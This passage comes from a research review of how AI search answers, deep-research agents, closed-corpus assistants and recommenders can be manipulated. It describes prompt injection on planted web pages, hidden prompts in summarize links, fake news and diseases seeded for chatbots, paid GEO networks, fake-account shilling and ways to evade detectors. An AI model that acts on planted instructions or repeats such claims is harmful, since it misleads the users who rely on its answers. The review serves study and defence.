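Even the 10% may be high for supplement questions in general. The questions came from Reddit posts, so searches based on them are probably more likely than most to return Reddit pages. Still, one report in ten is a lot when the subject is what to swallow or inject. On the live web, a reader might have searched for the compound and bought whatever a seller offered under that name. The paper's printed example replaces the names of the real and invented compounds with placeholders.

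### Invented products on the live web

An emulator needs access to the traffic between an agent and its search engine, which outsiders don't have for a commercial service. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested two such services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, by putting 50 dummy pages on a domain they controlled. The pages presented invented cameras, books and news, and some included instructions for the language model to favour the page's product.

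The pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so strangers were unlikely to find them. For the same reason, each service had to be told to look for products on the researchers' own domain. Bing then recommended the camera promoted by the attack 2.5 times as often as a comparable rival. Without the attack, it had recommended both every time, so the whole difference came from Bing recommending the rival less often. Against real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

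Because Nestaas and colleagues owned every page in a contest, they could also vary the number of attackers, which nobody could do with real sellers. Each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but when several attacked at once, the services recommended each of them less often than if none had attacked. Perplexity, running the model Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything.

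This kind of test can prove that a commercial service, including its unseen stages, will act on planted text. It is much less useful for estimating how often that would happen to an ordinary user. Naming the domain in the question makes exposure close to certain, so the 59.4% should be compared with Co-STORM's 50.6%, not its 30.7%. Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely phrase questions this way, and they also ran a check without naming the domain. They added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that it was the only reliable source about the laboratory, then asked a general question about the laboratory. Both services were affected, and several of the models behind them repeated the claim. The check shows that the attack can work without naming a domain, but not how hard it is to rank near the top, because the page already did for that question. The subject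 was the team's own laboratory, which limited the harm to people who wanted to read about it.

### The hot-dog page

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether a false claim on a new web page would reach chatbots' answers. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, and he put himself first, citing a championship that never took place. By his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search and ChatGPT were all repeating the story less than 24 hours later, but Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The short delay suggests that the systems found the article through live web search rather than training data.

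Germain took some care to avoid harming people. The others in his ranking were invented or were real reporters who had agreed to appear. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he decided against calling himself the best technology reporter, which might not have been ethical, and looked for something sillier. Nobody was likely to base a decision on the answer.

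The test shows that the whole path can work on commercial services, including the indexing step, which the Cornell emulator does not test. But the harmless topic made it easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data show essentially no interest in the subject, so a single page could dominate it. On a contested question such as which camera to buy, a new page would compete with thousands of others. Germain also didn't publish how many times he asked or how many answers repeated the story, so the success rate is unknown. He did find companies influencing AI answers about health and personal finance, which is better evidence about contested topics than the hot dog test.

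A live test also changes what it measures. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that put her first, a chatbot kept naming Germain. He told Scientific American that this was probably because other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. After he published his results, nobody could repeat the experiment under the same conditions.

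### An invented disease with real symptoms

A test can still reach the public even if its subject is invented. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter it out. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). The preprints were full of jokes, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up.

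By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that only described discoloured eyelids, without naming the condition. Unlike the hot-dog story, which could reach only people who asked about hot-dog-eating journalists, bixonimania could reach anyone who asked about sore eyes.

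Scientists cited the preprints too. The journal Cureus retracted a dermatology paper over three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease (*Retraction*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026). The paper's authors disagreed with the decision. The retraction notice doesn't name the disease, but the Nurse.org article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* identifies it as bixonimania. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), was available to cite for 23 months, from 6 May 2024 until the server withdrew it on 10 April 2026.

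A researcher planning a test page should check which real questions might lead people to it, and avoid health, money and any other topic where people might act on what they read. The page also needs a removal date, and someone has to check afterwards that search engines and chatbots have stopped repeating its claims.

### Planting text about real topics

By planting false text on real pages about real topics, a researcher could learn nearly everything the other tests leave open, including whether moderators catch the text and whether people believe the result. But this would deceive people who never agreed to take part. The researcher cannot confine the text to the system under test, because forum members and every other AI service that retrieves the page will also read it. A false claim can take business from a real company or lead someone to buy a bad product, and deleting the original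 doesn't remove the copies.

The closest documented case was an experiment on a Reddit forum, not an attack on a search system. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments without telling the forum's members or moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen."

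According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit banned the accounts and issued legal demands to the researchers. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment beforehand, but its decisions were not binding. The researchers shared a preliminary write-up but then decided not to publish the results, so the forum's members were subjected to a study that will probably add little to public knowledge.

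Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice with two commercial agents, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. Both search from their companies' own servers, where GEOSTORM cannot intervene. A full test would have required posting a false recommendation on a real page and waiting for search engines to index it. The team refused, saying this would pollute information other people rely on.

As a result, both factors in the calculation remain unknown for these agents. The team could see which pages the agents cited, and Gemini's agent cited user-generated pages far more often than OpenAI's did. But citations reveal only some of the pages an agent retrieved, and they don't show whether it would repeat a planted sentence, since the companies might filter retrieved text or check recommendations against other sources. The evidence supports only the paper's description of Gemini's agent as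 "potentially vulnerable".

Researchers could narrow the gap by using dummy pages like those of Nestaas and colleagues to estimate how often a commercial agent repeats planted text it has received. The estimate would be rough, since an agent may trust a popular Reddit thread more than an unknown website. The companies could get much better estimates, since either of them could run an emulator on its own servers and measure both factors without publishing anything.

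### What terms of service allow

A researcher who uses a harmless test page still has to ask the chatbot about it many times to measure the attack's success rate, because chatbots vary their answers. If the true rate is about 30%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 320 independent runs. Few people will type that many questions by hand, and a proper study needs a similar number of runs without the attack for comparison.

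Google's spam policies forbid automated queries to its search engine without express permission and state that such queries also violate its Terms of Service. The terms themselves bar automated access that ignores machine-readable instructions on Google's pages, such as a robots.txt file, which tells programs what they may collect. The spam policies make no exception for research. They also do not mention intermediaries like Serper, so a researcher who gets Google results through one should not assume that its terms alone determine whether this is allowed.

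The planted page can also break Google's policies, which define spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search. Google added that wording after Germain's test and says it only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. A site that breaks the policies may rank lower or vanish from the results, which could end an experiment halfway through. If the planted text then stopped appearing, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had resisted the attack, when Google's spam team had demoted or removed the page.

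Attackers can ignore these rules, but university researchers usually can't, so outsiders tend to test with a few manual queries or on open-source agents. Independent evidence is therefore weakest for the most widely used systems. Some companies sell developers access to interfaces that allow automated use, but these may run a different version from the one the public sees. Otherwise the researcher has to ask for permission, which gives the company advance notice and a chance to refuse. A paper that reports a success rate for a commercial service should therefore state how the queries were sent, how many there were, on what dates, and whether the operator had agreed.

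## Comparing the safeguards of deployed search and question-answering systems

Suppose someone adds a comment to a popular Reddit thread recommending a towing company that doesn't exist. A person using ordinary web search sees a link to the thread among many others and has to open it and scroll down to find the comment. An AI answer built on the same search may include the recommendation as a plain sentence. A deep-research agent runs more searches, so it is more likely to find the thread. An assistant that answers only from a company's internal manuals will never retrieve it, but a false sentence in one of those manuals could mislead every employee who asks about it, without affecting anyone on the open web.

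The table compares these four kinds of system. Most entries for the first two come from Google's documents and outside measurements of Google. Entries marked "Inferred" are based on how such systems usually work rather than on a document or measurement.

| | Ranked web search | AI answers built on web search | Deep-research agents | Question answering over a closed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the corpus | Anyone who can publish a page or post on a public site | Same as web search | Same as web search | A limited group, plus outsiders if emails or uploads enter (inferred) |
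| Signals besides text match | Links between pages, quality of the whole site | Search ranking, then a separate selection (inferred) | Search ranking, then the agent's own selection | Often none (inferred) |
| Sources read per question | About 32 links on a Google results page, of which the user opens a few (inferred) | Google cites a median of 8; number read unknown | 6 to 28 pages on average for three open-source agents; unknown for commercial ones | A few passages, usually from one retrieval step |
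| What is screened | Spam, by automated systems and human reviewers | Same spam rules; Google also withholds answers on some sensitive topics | Whatever the search engine removes; further screening by commercial agents unknown | Who may add documents; the text itself often goes unchecked (inferred) |
| What the user sees | A list of links with short extracts | One written answer with some sources | A long report with citations | One written answer, with or without sources |
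| How bad content is removed | The search engine demotes or drops the page; the site or platform can delete it | Same as web search | Same as web search, but finished reports keep the claim (inferred) | An administrator deletes the document and its vectors (inferred) |

### A list of links and a written answer

Web search engines rank pages by more than their text. Google's spam policies forbid buying links to raise a page's ranking, which implies that links count. According to the same policies, Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its site. A gibberish passage on an unknown website therefore has little chance of reaching anyone, even if its vector closely matches the question's. A post on a well-regarded forum probably benefits from the forum's standing, even if no editor has read it.

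*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary results on the same pages. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States, each from a browser with no history. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

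The 7,583 overviews had a median of eight references each, while the first page of ordinary results had about 32 links on average. User-generated content (UGC) made up 14.2% of the references and 49.9% of the ordinary links, or roughly one UGC reference per overview and 16 UGC links in the results below it. The ordinary results look more exposed if we consider only the amount of UGC.

However, a reader can see that a link leads to Facebook and skip it, or open two links and compare them. In a written answer, the model has already made that comparison and restates every claim in the same neutral prose, so a claim from one anonymous comment can read like a claim from a newspaper. The reader has to open the reference to find out the source. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so people probably check less than they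 used to.

Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the sources from 0 to 1, using ratings of news sites by experts and the public. The overviews' references averaged 0.732 and the ordinary links 0.611, but only about half of the links and 60% of the references had scores. When the team compared each overview with only the first scored link in the same results, the links averaged 0.777 and the overviews' references 0.740, so a person who habitually clicks the top result would not get better sources from the overview.

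About 30% of the domains cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. Google must therefore select sources for overviews somewhat differently, and an overview may still cite a page that has been pushed off the first page of results. Google doesn't seem to favour user-generated content such as forum posts when it selects these extra sources, though. Such content made up only 3.4% of the references from outside the first page, compared with 18.5% of those from the first page.

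To check accuracy, the researchers split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, though the true rate may be closer to 5% because the team could not read the social media pages that some overviews cited. Most of the unsupported claims were not addressed in the cited pages, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. This kind of check finds the overview model's own mistakes but not planted text, because a false claim copied accurately from a forum counts as supported.

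### Many searches for one question

A deep-research agent's repeated searches give a planted page more chances to appear. Suppose a page turns up in 10% of the searches someone might run on a topic. A single search has a 10% chance of finding it. With ten independent searches the chance would be

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ = 0.65.

An agent's searches on one question overlap, so the real figure would lie somewhere between 10% and 65%.

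Zhang and colleagues found that, in unaltered runs, STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. The share of UGC varied less, from 17% to 23%, so STORM retrieved about five UGC pages per question and OmniThink about one and a half. For every agent, at least ten of the eleven topics had a UGC page that appeared for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions.

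Reading more sources could protect users if the agent checked whether they agreed, but no one else has written about a company that doesn't exist, so nothing on the web contradicts a claim about it. The open-source agents also don't filter the text within a page, so they take in a planted comment along with the genuine ones. OmniThink comes closest because it keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing. This removes irrelevant text, but a planted recommendation is usually written to be relevant.

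### A closed corpus stays closed only if its sources do

Many organisations run assistants that search only their own documents. The operator usually knows the sources in advance, and few people can add to them. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers studying RAG poisoning generally assume that the attacker has write access, which is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. Zou and colleagues, for example, measured PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate after putting five texts into the corpus. If only three trusted editors can add documents, an outsider first has to deceive or compromise one of them.

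An operator can lose the protection of a closed corpus without changing the retriever or the language model. If a company adds its support inbox so that the assistant can learn from past cases, anyone who knows the email address can write to the corpus. Adding job applications, invoices or supplier documents also lets outsiders write to it. The risk is less obvious when the corpus is copied from the open web. A downloaded copy of Wikipedia is closed to new edits, but it keeps any false edits present on the day of the download, even after Wikipedia's editors have corrected them.

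Once planted text is inside, a closed corpus may offer less protection than the web. The system may have no links or site reputations to weigh, and if only two documents deal with a question, a planted third can easily become the best match. Employees may also trust an internal answer more than a web page. But planted text is easier to remove from a closed corpus, because the operator can often see who added a document and delete it without waiting for another company. These points are inferences from how such systems work, so an operator should check them against its own system.

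### What Google documents about its safeguards

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to cover manipulation of AI answers, which its *Latest documentation updates* lists as a clarification. Schwartz quotes both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition covered deceiving users and manipulating Search into ranking content highly. The new one also covers manipulation aimed at "featuring content prominently", which is broader than ranking.

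Google enforces the policies through automated systems that run constantly, including SpamBrain, which it describes as its AI-based spam-prevention system. Human reviewers can also penalise a site, which Google calls a manual action. Since April 2026, Google has said it may use spam reports from the public as grounds for a manual action.

Google occasionally makes a notable improvement to its automated systems and announces it as a spam update. Google's status dashboard lists four in 2026, in March, June, August and September. The June update, the first after the change in wording, began on 24 June and took two days and one hour. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) quotes Google calling it "a normal spam update" and reports that it did not target link spam or site reputation abuse.

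Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* lists manipulation of AI answers as one of the violations the June update targets, and reports that Google hasn't said how it will enforce that rule. The rule and the date of the update are documented, but neither article gives evidence that the update changed what AI answers repeat, so any effect on planted text is an inference.

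Google's penalties work better against websites built for an attack than against comments on popular forums. Google can demote a website that someone built to promote an invented product. If the promotion is a comment in a popular Reddit thread, demoting the thread would also make the genuine advice in it harder to find. Only Reddit or the forum's moderators can remove just the comment. The forum comments that Google's policies list as examples of link spam contain links with wording chosen for search engines, whereas a comment that only names a product has no link to detect.

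Google has also added context labels to some Reddit-sourced material in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal. The labels restore some of the context readers would get from a list of links by showing that a claim came from a forum. The claim stays in the answer, and its effect depends on whether readers notice the label.

Another documented safeguard is to give no AI answer. Google says it withholds AI overviews on sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving or dangerous topics. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of searches about politics, well below the average, but on 26.6% of health searches, about twice the average, so this safeguard may not cover medical questions.

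On the day it changed the policy, Google published a guide to appearing in AI answers. *Google Just Published Its First Official Guide to AI Search Optimization*, a summary by the consultancy Previsible, quotes Google's advice that seeking inauthentic mentions of a brand "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google's reason is that ranking systems favour quality and spam systems filter out the rest. Outsiders can test at least part of this claim about the safeguards' effectiveness by looking at which pages AI answers cite.

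### What commercial assistants cite

Citations are also the main outside evidence about products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), which summarises the audit, the assistants cited a few domains repeatedly and many others rarely across 712 real queries. Such an audit can't show whether a company screened out a page, ranked it too low or never found it.

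Company statements can fill this gap only if they describe screening. OpenAI says Deep Research analyses hundreds of online sources, but that description doesn't cover what it discards. According to Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, Microsoft reported in 2026 that some "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden prompts designed to make assistants recommend particular companies. This attack needs no access to a corpus because the user's click delivers the text. The report doesn't establish what Copilot does with planted text on an ordinary web page.

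Zhang and colleagues put their 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and counted the citations. Gemini's agent cited 5,157 pages, of which 623 (12.1%) were user-generated content (UGC). OpenAI's cited 748, of which three (0.4%) were UGC. Gemini's reports averaged 29.3 citations each, compared with 4.2 for OpenAI's. An average Gemini report therefore cited three or four UGC pages, while at most three of OpenAI's 176 reports cited any.

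The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has a better safeguard. Its agent may avoid forums, or it may read them without citing them, for instance by learning a product's name from a Reddit thread and then citing the manufacturer's website. Both agents were 2025 versions, so the figures may no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 7% to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy to modify. Even 7% is far above 0.4%, so the result for OpenAI's agent shouldn't be extended to its other products.

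The 12.1% for Gemini's agent and the 14.2% for AI Overviews aren't directly comparable because the two studies define UGC differently. Zhang and colleagues include Wikipedia, while Xu and colleagues exclude it because its editors enforce content rules. Adding English Wikipedia would raise the figure for AI Overviews to about 18.6%. The mix of UGC sites also differs. Reddit accounts for about 7% of all citations by Gemini's agent but under 1% of those in AI Overviews, where YouTube, Facebook and Instagram dominate. This matters because an attacker can add text to someone else's Reddit thread but can't change someone else's video.

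The questions differ too. Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people rely on forum advice, while about half of the searches in the AI Overviews audit were about sports. UGC made up 11% of references for sports and 26% for shopping, though the shopping figure comes from only 23 overviews. People who want to promote a product care about shopping questions, so the overall figure of 14.2% probably understates UGC's share in the answers they care about most.

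A large number of sources doesn't guarantee independent ones. In June and July 2026, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, sent the same 500 questions to both search engines. The Chinese-language overviews showed an average of 15 different hosts each on Baidu and about 19 on Google. But a single host supplied 27.1% of all source appearances on Baidu, while the most common host on Google supplied 6.6%. Several of the most frequent hosts on Baidu were Baidu's own services, including Baijiahao, where members of the public publish articles. Baijiahao is therefore an obvious place to post for someone who wants to influence Baidu's answers, but Baidu controls the platform and could remove the posts.

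### A paid network that writes for AI assistants

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing web content so that AI answer systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. Some GEO is harmless, such as stating a product's specifications clearly. Agencies also sell it as a service, publishing promotional articles for clients through accounts that look independent. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) traced one network of such accounts in China to the AI answers that cite its articles.

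The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, which revealed two of the network's accounts. They then searched for the names of other clients those accounts promoted and found more accounts promoting the same clients. They kept the accounts that showed signs of coordination, such as several accounts posting about one client within a day. They found 3,755 accounts this way on three platforms, including Bilibili and Baijiahao. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. That count depends on automated labels, which agreed with a human annotator on 89% of a small sample.

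These accounts have very few followers (the median network account on Bilibili had nine), so their articles depend on search engines and assistants to reach readers. Many of the articles rank the products in a category and put the client first, under a title that resembles a question a buyer might type.

Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants about product categories that the network targets, then examined the cited pages they could retrieve. Known network accounts had written 4.5% of those pages. Including copies on other sites, which the team recognised mainly by their titles, raised the share to 7.2%. Including every page that named the client raised it to 20%, but that figure includes genuine coverage. The team chose questions on topics the network writes about, so these figures don't apply to AI answers in general.

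The shares varied widely between assistants. Baidu's Wenxin did worst, with 18% of its cited pages written by known network accounts. ChatGPT's share was 0%, even after counting copies, and it counts as affected only under the loosest definition. This doesn't show that OpenAI has a good filter, because assistants made outside China may read less from Chinese platforms. Wenxin drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, while ChatGPT drew none.

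It is harder to establish whether the articles change the answers. In a second set of questions about 14 clients, answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. Nobody knows how often the answers would have named these clients without the articles. Answers named the client in 59% of cases when a cited page named it and in 15% otherwise. The articles could explain this gap, but well-known brands would also appear more often in both pages and answers. Clients that published more were not named more often, which is evidence against the idea that more articles simply lead to more mentions.

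Some assistants handled the same claim better than others. The network had promoted one client, a bicycle brand, as the "king" of a supposed traditional ranking. Wenxin repeated this in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from a network article. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the team asked about another client, which gives stock-market advice, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it. An assistant can weigh promotion against other evidence when such evidence exists, but an invented product has no regulatory record.

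The network's promotion is also hard to remove. In March 2026, Chinese national television exposed a GEO service that had made assistants recommend a fictitious product, but the number of network accounts publishing promotion each month did not fall afterwards. On Bilibili, titles with rankings fell from 50% of the promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles based on buyers' questions became more common. Articles also spread quickly, so deleting one page leaves copies that assistants can still find. Of the 1,394 articles that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour.

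Google claims that its spam systems filter out inauthentic mentions. This can be partly checked because the first set of questions ran from 13 to 24 October 2026, after the June, August and September spam updates. Known network accounts had still written 2% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. With copies included, the share was 3% for AI Overviews and 5% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The filtering is therefore incomplete, at least for these questions in Chinese. The updates may still have helped, but nobody took the same measurement before them.

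### Whether academic tests describe deployed systems

Wen and colleagues argue that academic work on GEO misses much of what happens in deployed systems. They compared five academic papers from 2024 and 2025 with the public materials of four companies that sell GEO services. The papers generally assume that the attacker's text is already among the documents the model reads, then measure how much it changes the answer. Four of the five tested this offline. The fifth, by Nestaas and colleagues, used live assistants but directed them to the researchers' own domain.

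Companies can't assume that an assistant will retrieve the text they write for clients. According to Wen and colleagues, these companies write many versions to match different phrasings of a question and post them on the client's site and on outside platforms. They then query live assistants repeatedly, see which pages get cited and adjust the content. An offline test of one altered page doesn't measure the effect of posting across sites and adjusting repeatedly, or how long the effect lasts.

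Evidence from the Chinese network supports this description. Of its 320 lesser-known clients, 82% appeared on at least two platforms. Among those with at least 50 articles, the median length of a client's longest campaign was 196 days. Tests of a single page don't reproduce publishing on multiple platforms over several months.

A test that assumes the planted text is retrieved can exaggerate the problem, so Wen and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that academic tests mainly underestimate it. In the Cornell experiment on supplements, most runs never retrieved the planted text, so the overall success rate was far below the rate among runs that did. Planting text on many pages might narrow that gap, while an isolated comment might never be retrieved. Readers therefore need to know which steps a laboratory test skipped before deciding whether its result is too high or too low.

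The paper's industry evidence comes from company websites and technical blogs, which is a weakness because companies that sell visibility have a reason to present their methods as effective. Tang and colleagues found that vendors advertise placement as a reliable way to get into AI answers, but the measured results varied greatly between product categories. A vendor's chart of rising citations may be accurate without showing that the vendor's articles caused the rise.

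Wen and colleagues also ran a small test of citation stability, giving seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions in both original and reworded form. For the Gemini models, every rewording changed the set of cited domains. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, which repeating the identical question would reveal. The result is consistent with the Cornell finding that the same forum pages recur, because one popular thread can stay on the list of citations while most of the others change. Such a thread is more useful to an attacker than a page that appears for only one wording.

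Wen and colleagues accept that offline tests are necessary, because live systems change and outsiders can't inspect them, but they also want live audits. They estimate that an audit through public APIs costs roughly $50 to $300. Such audits could follow an assistant for weeks and show whether a brand keeps appearing after a spam update, but they couldn't show why a brand disappeared.

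## Attacks on recommendation systems and the safeguards against them

A recommender has no query to compare items with, so it predicts what someone wants mostly from what that person and many others have done before. Anyone with an account adds to that record, so an attacker can influence recommendations without writing any text.

### What a recommender learns from

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which starts from a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A filled cell records a rating, a click or a purchase, and nearly all cells are empty. In one standard version, the program gives every user and every item a vector and predicts a rating from their inner product. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce the total error

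Σ (r − u · v)²,

where r is a recorded rating, u is the user's vector, v is the item's vector, and the sum runs over all recorded ratings. An extra term keeps the vectors from growing too long. Items that the same people like end up with similar vectors, although the program has no idea what the items are.

Fake accounts can manipulate a recommender that relies on joint purchases. Suppose 40 people bought a certain kettle. Eight of them also bought a well-known descaler, and one bought a rival brand. If ten fake accounts then buy the kettle and the rival, the shop's records will contain 11 joint purchases for the rival and eight for the known brand. The recommender would then start suggesting the rival to people who buy the kettle.

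Newer systems add a language model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe two designs. In one, the language model receives a person's history and the candidate items, as text or as codes that stand for items, and generates the recommendation itself. In the other, it turns item descriptions into vectors for a conventional recommender, which makes it easier to recommend new items that nobody has bought yet. Deployed examples include Kuaishou's OneRec, ByteDance's HLLM and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Sellers usually write their own titles and descriptions, so these systems give them another way to influence recommendations.

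| | Fake behaviour | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Accounts, and the clicks, ratings or orders they record | The title or description of the attacker's own item |
| When it takes effect | When the recommender next learns from its records | When the system next reads the text |
| What a check can examine | Timing, links between accounts, unusual combinations of items | Wording, recent edits, whether the claims are true |
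| Honest activity that looks similar | A sale that attracts many buyers at once | Ordinary advertising |

### Ten fake ratings

Suppose an item has 20 genuine ratings with an average of 3.0, and an attacker adds ten ratings of 5. The new average is

(20 × 3.0 + 10 × 5) / (20 + 10) = 110 / 30 ≈ 3.67.

If the item had 2,000 genuine ratings, the same ten fakes would raise the average only to 3.01, and the attacker would need 1,000 fakes to reach 3.67. Manipulating new and obscure items therefore takes the fewest fake ratings. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), a study of fake users controlled by a language model, likewise suggests that a few fake positives can have a large effect on unpopular items.

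A site can make fake ratings more expensive by counting ratings only from accounts that bought the item. Suppose the item costs $30, the site keeps a 15% commission, and the seller pays $4 for delivery. A competitor who wants to lower the rating pays $300 for ten fake ratings, and most of that money goes to the seller under attack. A seller who wants to raise the rating gets most of the price back, losing $4.50 in commission and $4 in delivery on each fake order, or $85 for ten. The rule therefore deters competitors much more than dishonest sellers.

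Requiring a purchase also forces the attacker to supply payment details and delivery addresses, which the site can compare across accounts. Attackers can still place fake orders, and *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (2026) is about repairing recommenders that have already learned from them. A purchase requirement doesn't help against fake views, clicks and likes, which cost nothing.

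### What fake accounts achieved in experiments

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *IndirectAD* that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users. They tried to promote items with 0.1% or less. Their attacker has half of the platform's data but doesn't know which recommender it uses, so the attacker designs the fake accounts using a stand-in model. These accounts link the promoted item to another item that the targeted users are more likely to accept.

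On a public dataset of Amazon book purchases with 21,965 users, ten fake accounts put the promoted book in the top 20 for 1.14% of the targeted users, up from zero. An older attack with the same number of accounts had no effect. All the rates in this test are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests a target group of roughly 1,050 people, so 1.14% would be about 12 of them, a good result for ten accounts but a small audience. The targeted users also had similar tastes, and when the attack targeted a random third of all users instead, the rate fell to 0.40%. On a dataset of film ratings, where the recommenders already showed the promoted films to 5–6% of targeted users, the attack added only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

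*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects on a recommender that generates item codes, the same general design as OneRec. The attacker can add fake histories to the training data and query the recommender, but can't see inside it. The attacker wants the promoted item to appear right after someone interacts with a particular popular item. On Amazon's industrial products, fake histories made up 0.5% of the data and raised the promoted item's top-ten rate by 36.7 percentage points. The rate rose by 21.5 points for office products and 23.2 points for short videos. A much simpler attack, with mostly random histories, still raised the rate by 19.9 points on industrial products, so an attacker with little skill could get more than half of the effect.

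The 36.7-point increase applies only to people who have just interacted with the popular item, so it can't be compared directly with Mao and colleagues' 1.14%. If those people were one in a hundred users, the increase across all users would be about 0.37 percentage points. The Cornell experiments on research agents involved the same distinction, between exposed runs and all runs.

### Looking for fake behaviour

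A filter for odd wording can't catch fake clicks or star ratings, because they contain no words and the items that the fake accounts interact with have genuine titles. If the site also asks for a written review, a language model can supply a fluent one. Checks on behaviour have to look for patterns, such as accounts that act at the same time or histories that combine items few real people would buy together.

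One established detector, published in 2015, starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion to connected users and items. When Zhang, Duan and colleagues set it to flag 1% of genuine users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging users at random would have caught. Mao and colleagues ran it on their own attack and got an AUROC of at most 0.22, which means it usually rated fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones.

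Mao and colleagues also built a simple check that scores each account by how often the items in its history occur together elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.72 against the full attack. Putting the telltale pair of items in only 30% of the fake accounts lowered the AUROC to 0.61, but it also lowered the share of targeted users who saw the promoted item from 0.74% to 0.40%. The check didn't stop the attack, but evading it this way reduced the attack's effect by nearly half.

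Some newer detectors also consider what the items are. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses behavioural tests that need little computation to find suspicious users, then has a language model judge whether the items in each user's history make sense together. The fake-orders study uses a similar idea to avoid penalising people whose interests change. Customers with new interests usually buy combinations of items that others have bought before, while fake orders often don't match such combinations. This distinction may not last, because fake users controlled by a language model can imitate plausible shopping. They were substantially harder to detect in the study that simulated them.

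### Rewriting an item's description

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of changing an item's text. In each test, a language model ranked seven to ten items, mostly products, in response to a short request. The researchers then changed one item's description and checked whether the item moved up, repeating this for 729 items from five public datasets. The model had no purchase histories, so the results measure the effect of text alone.

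The table shows five of the methods, tested on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The last column gives the share of altered texts flagged by a second language model, which the team set to flag 6% of the original descriptions.

| Type of change | Attacker's access to the ranking model | Moved to first place | Average gain in a ten-item list | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised word strings (StealthRank) | Full copy | 10% | 0.3 places | 100% |
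| Trial and error, written by a Llama model | Queries | 24% | 1.6 places | 60% |
| Trial and error, written by a Qwen model | Queries | 22% | 1.6 places | 22% |
| Rewrite combining several persuasive styles | None | 22% | 1.1 places | 31% |
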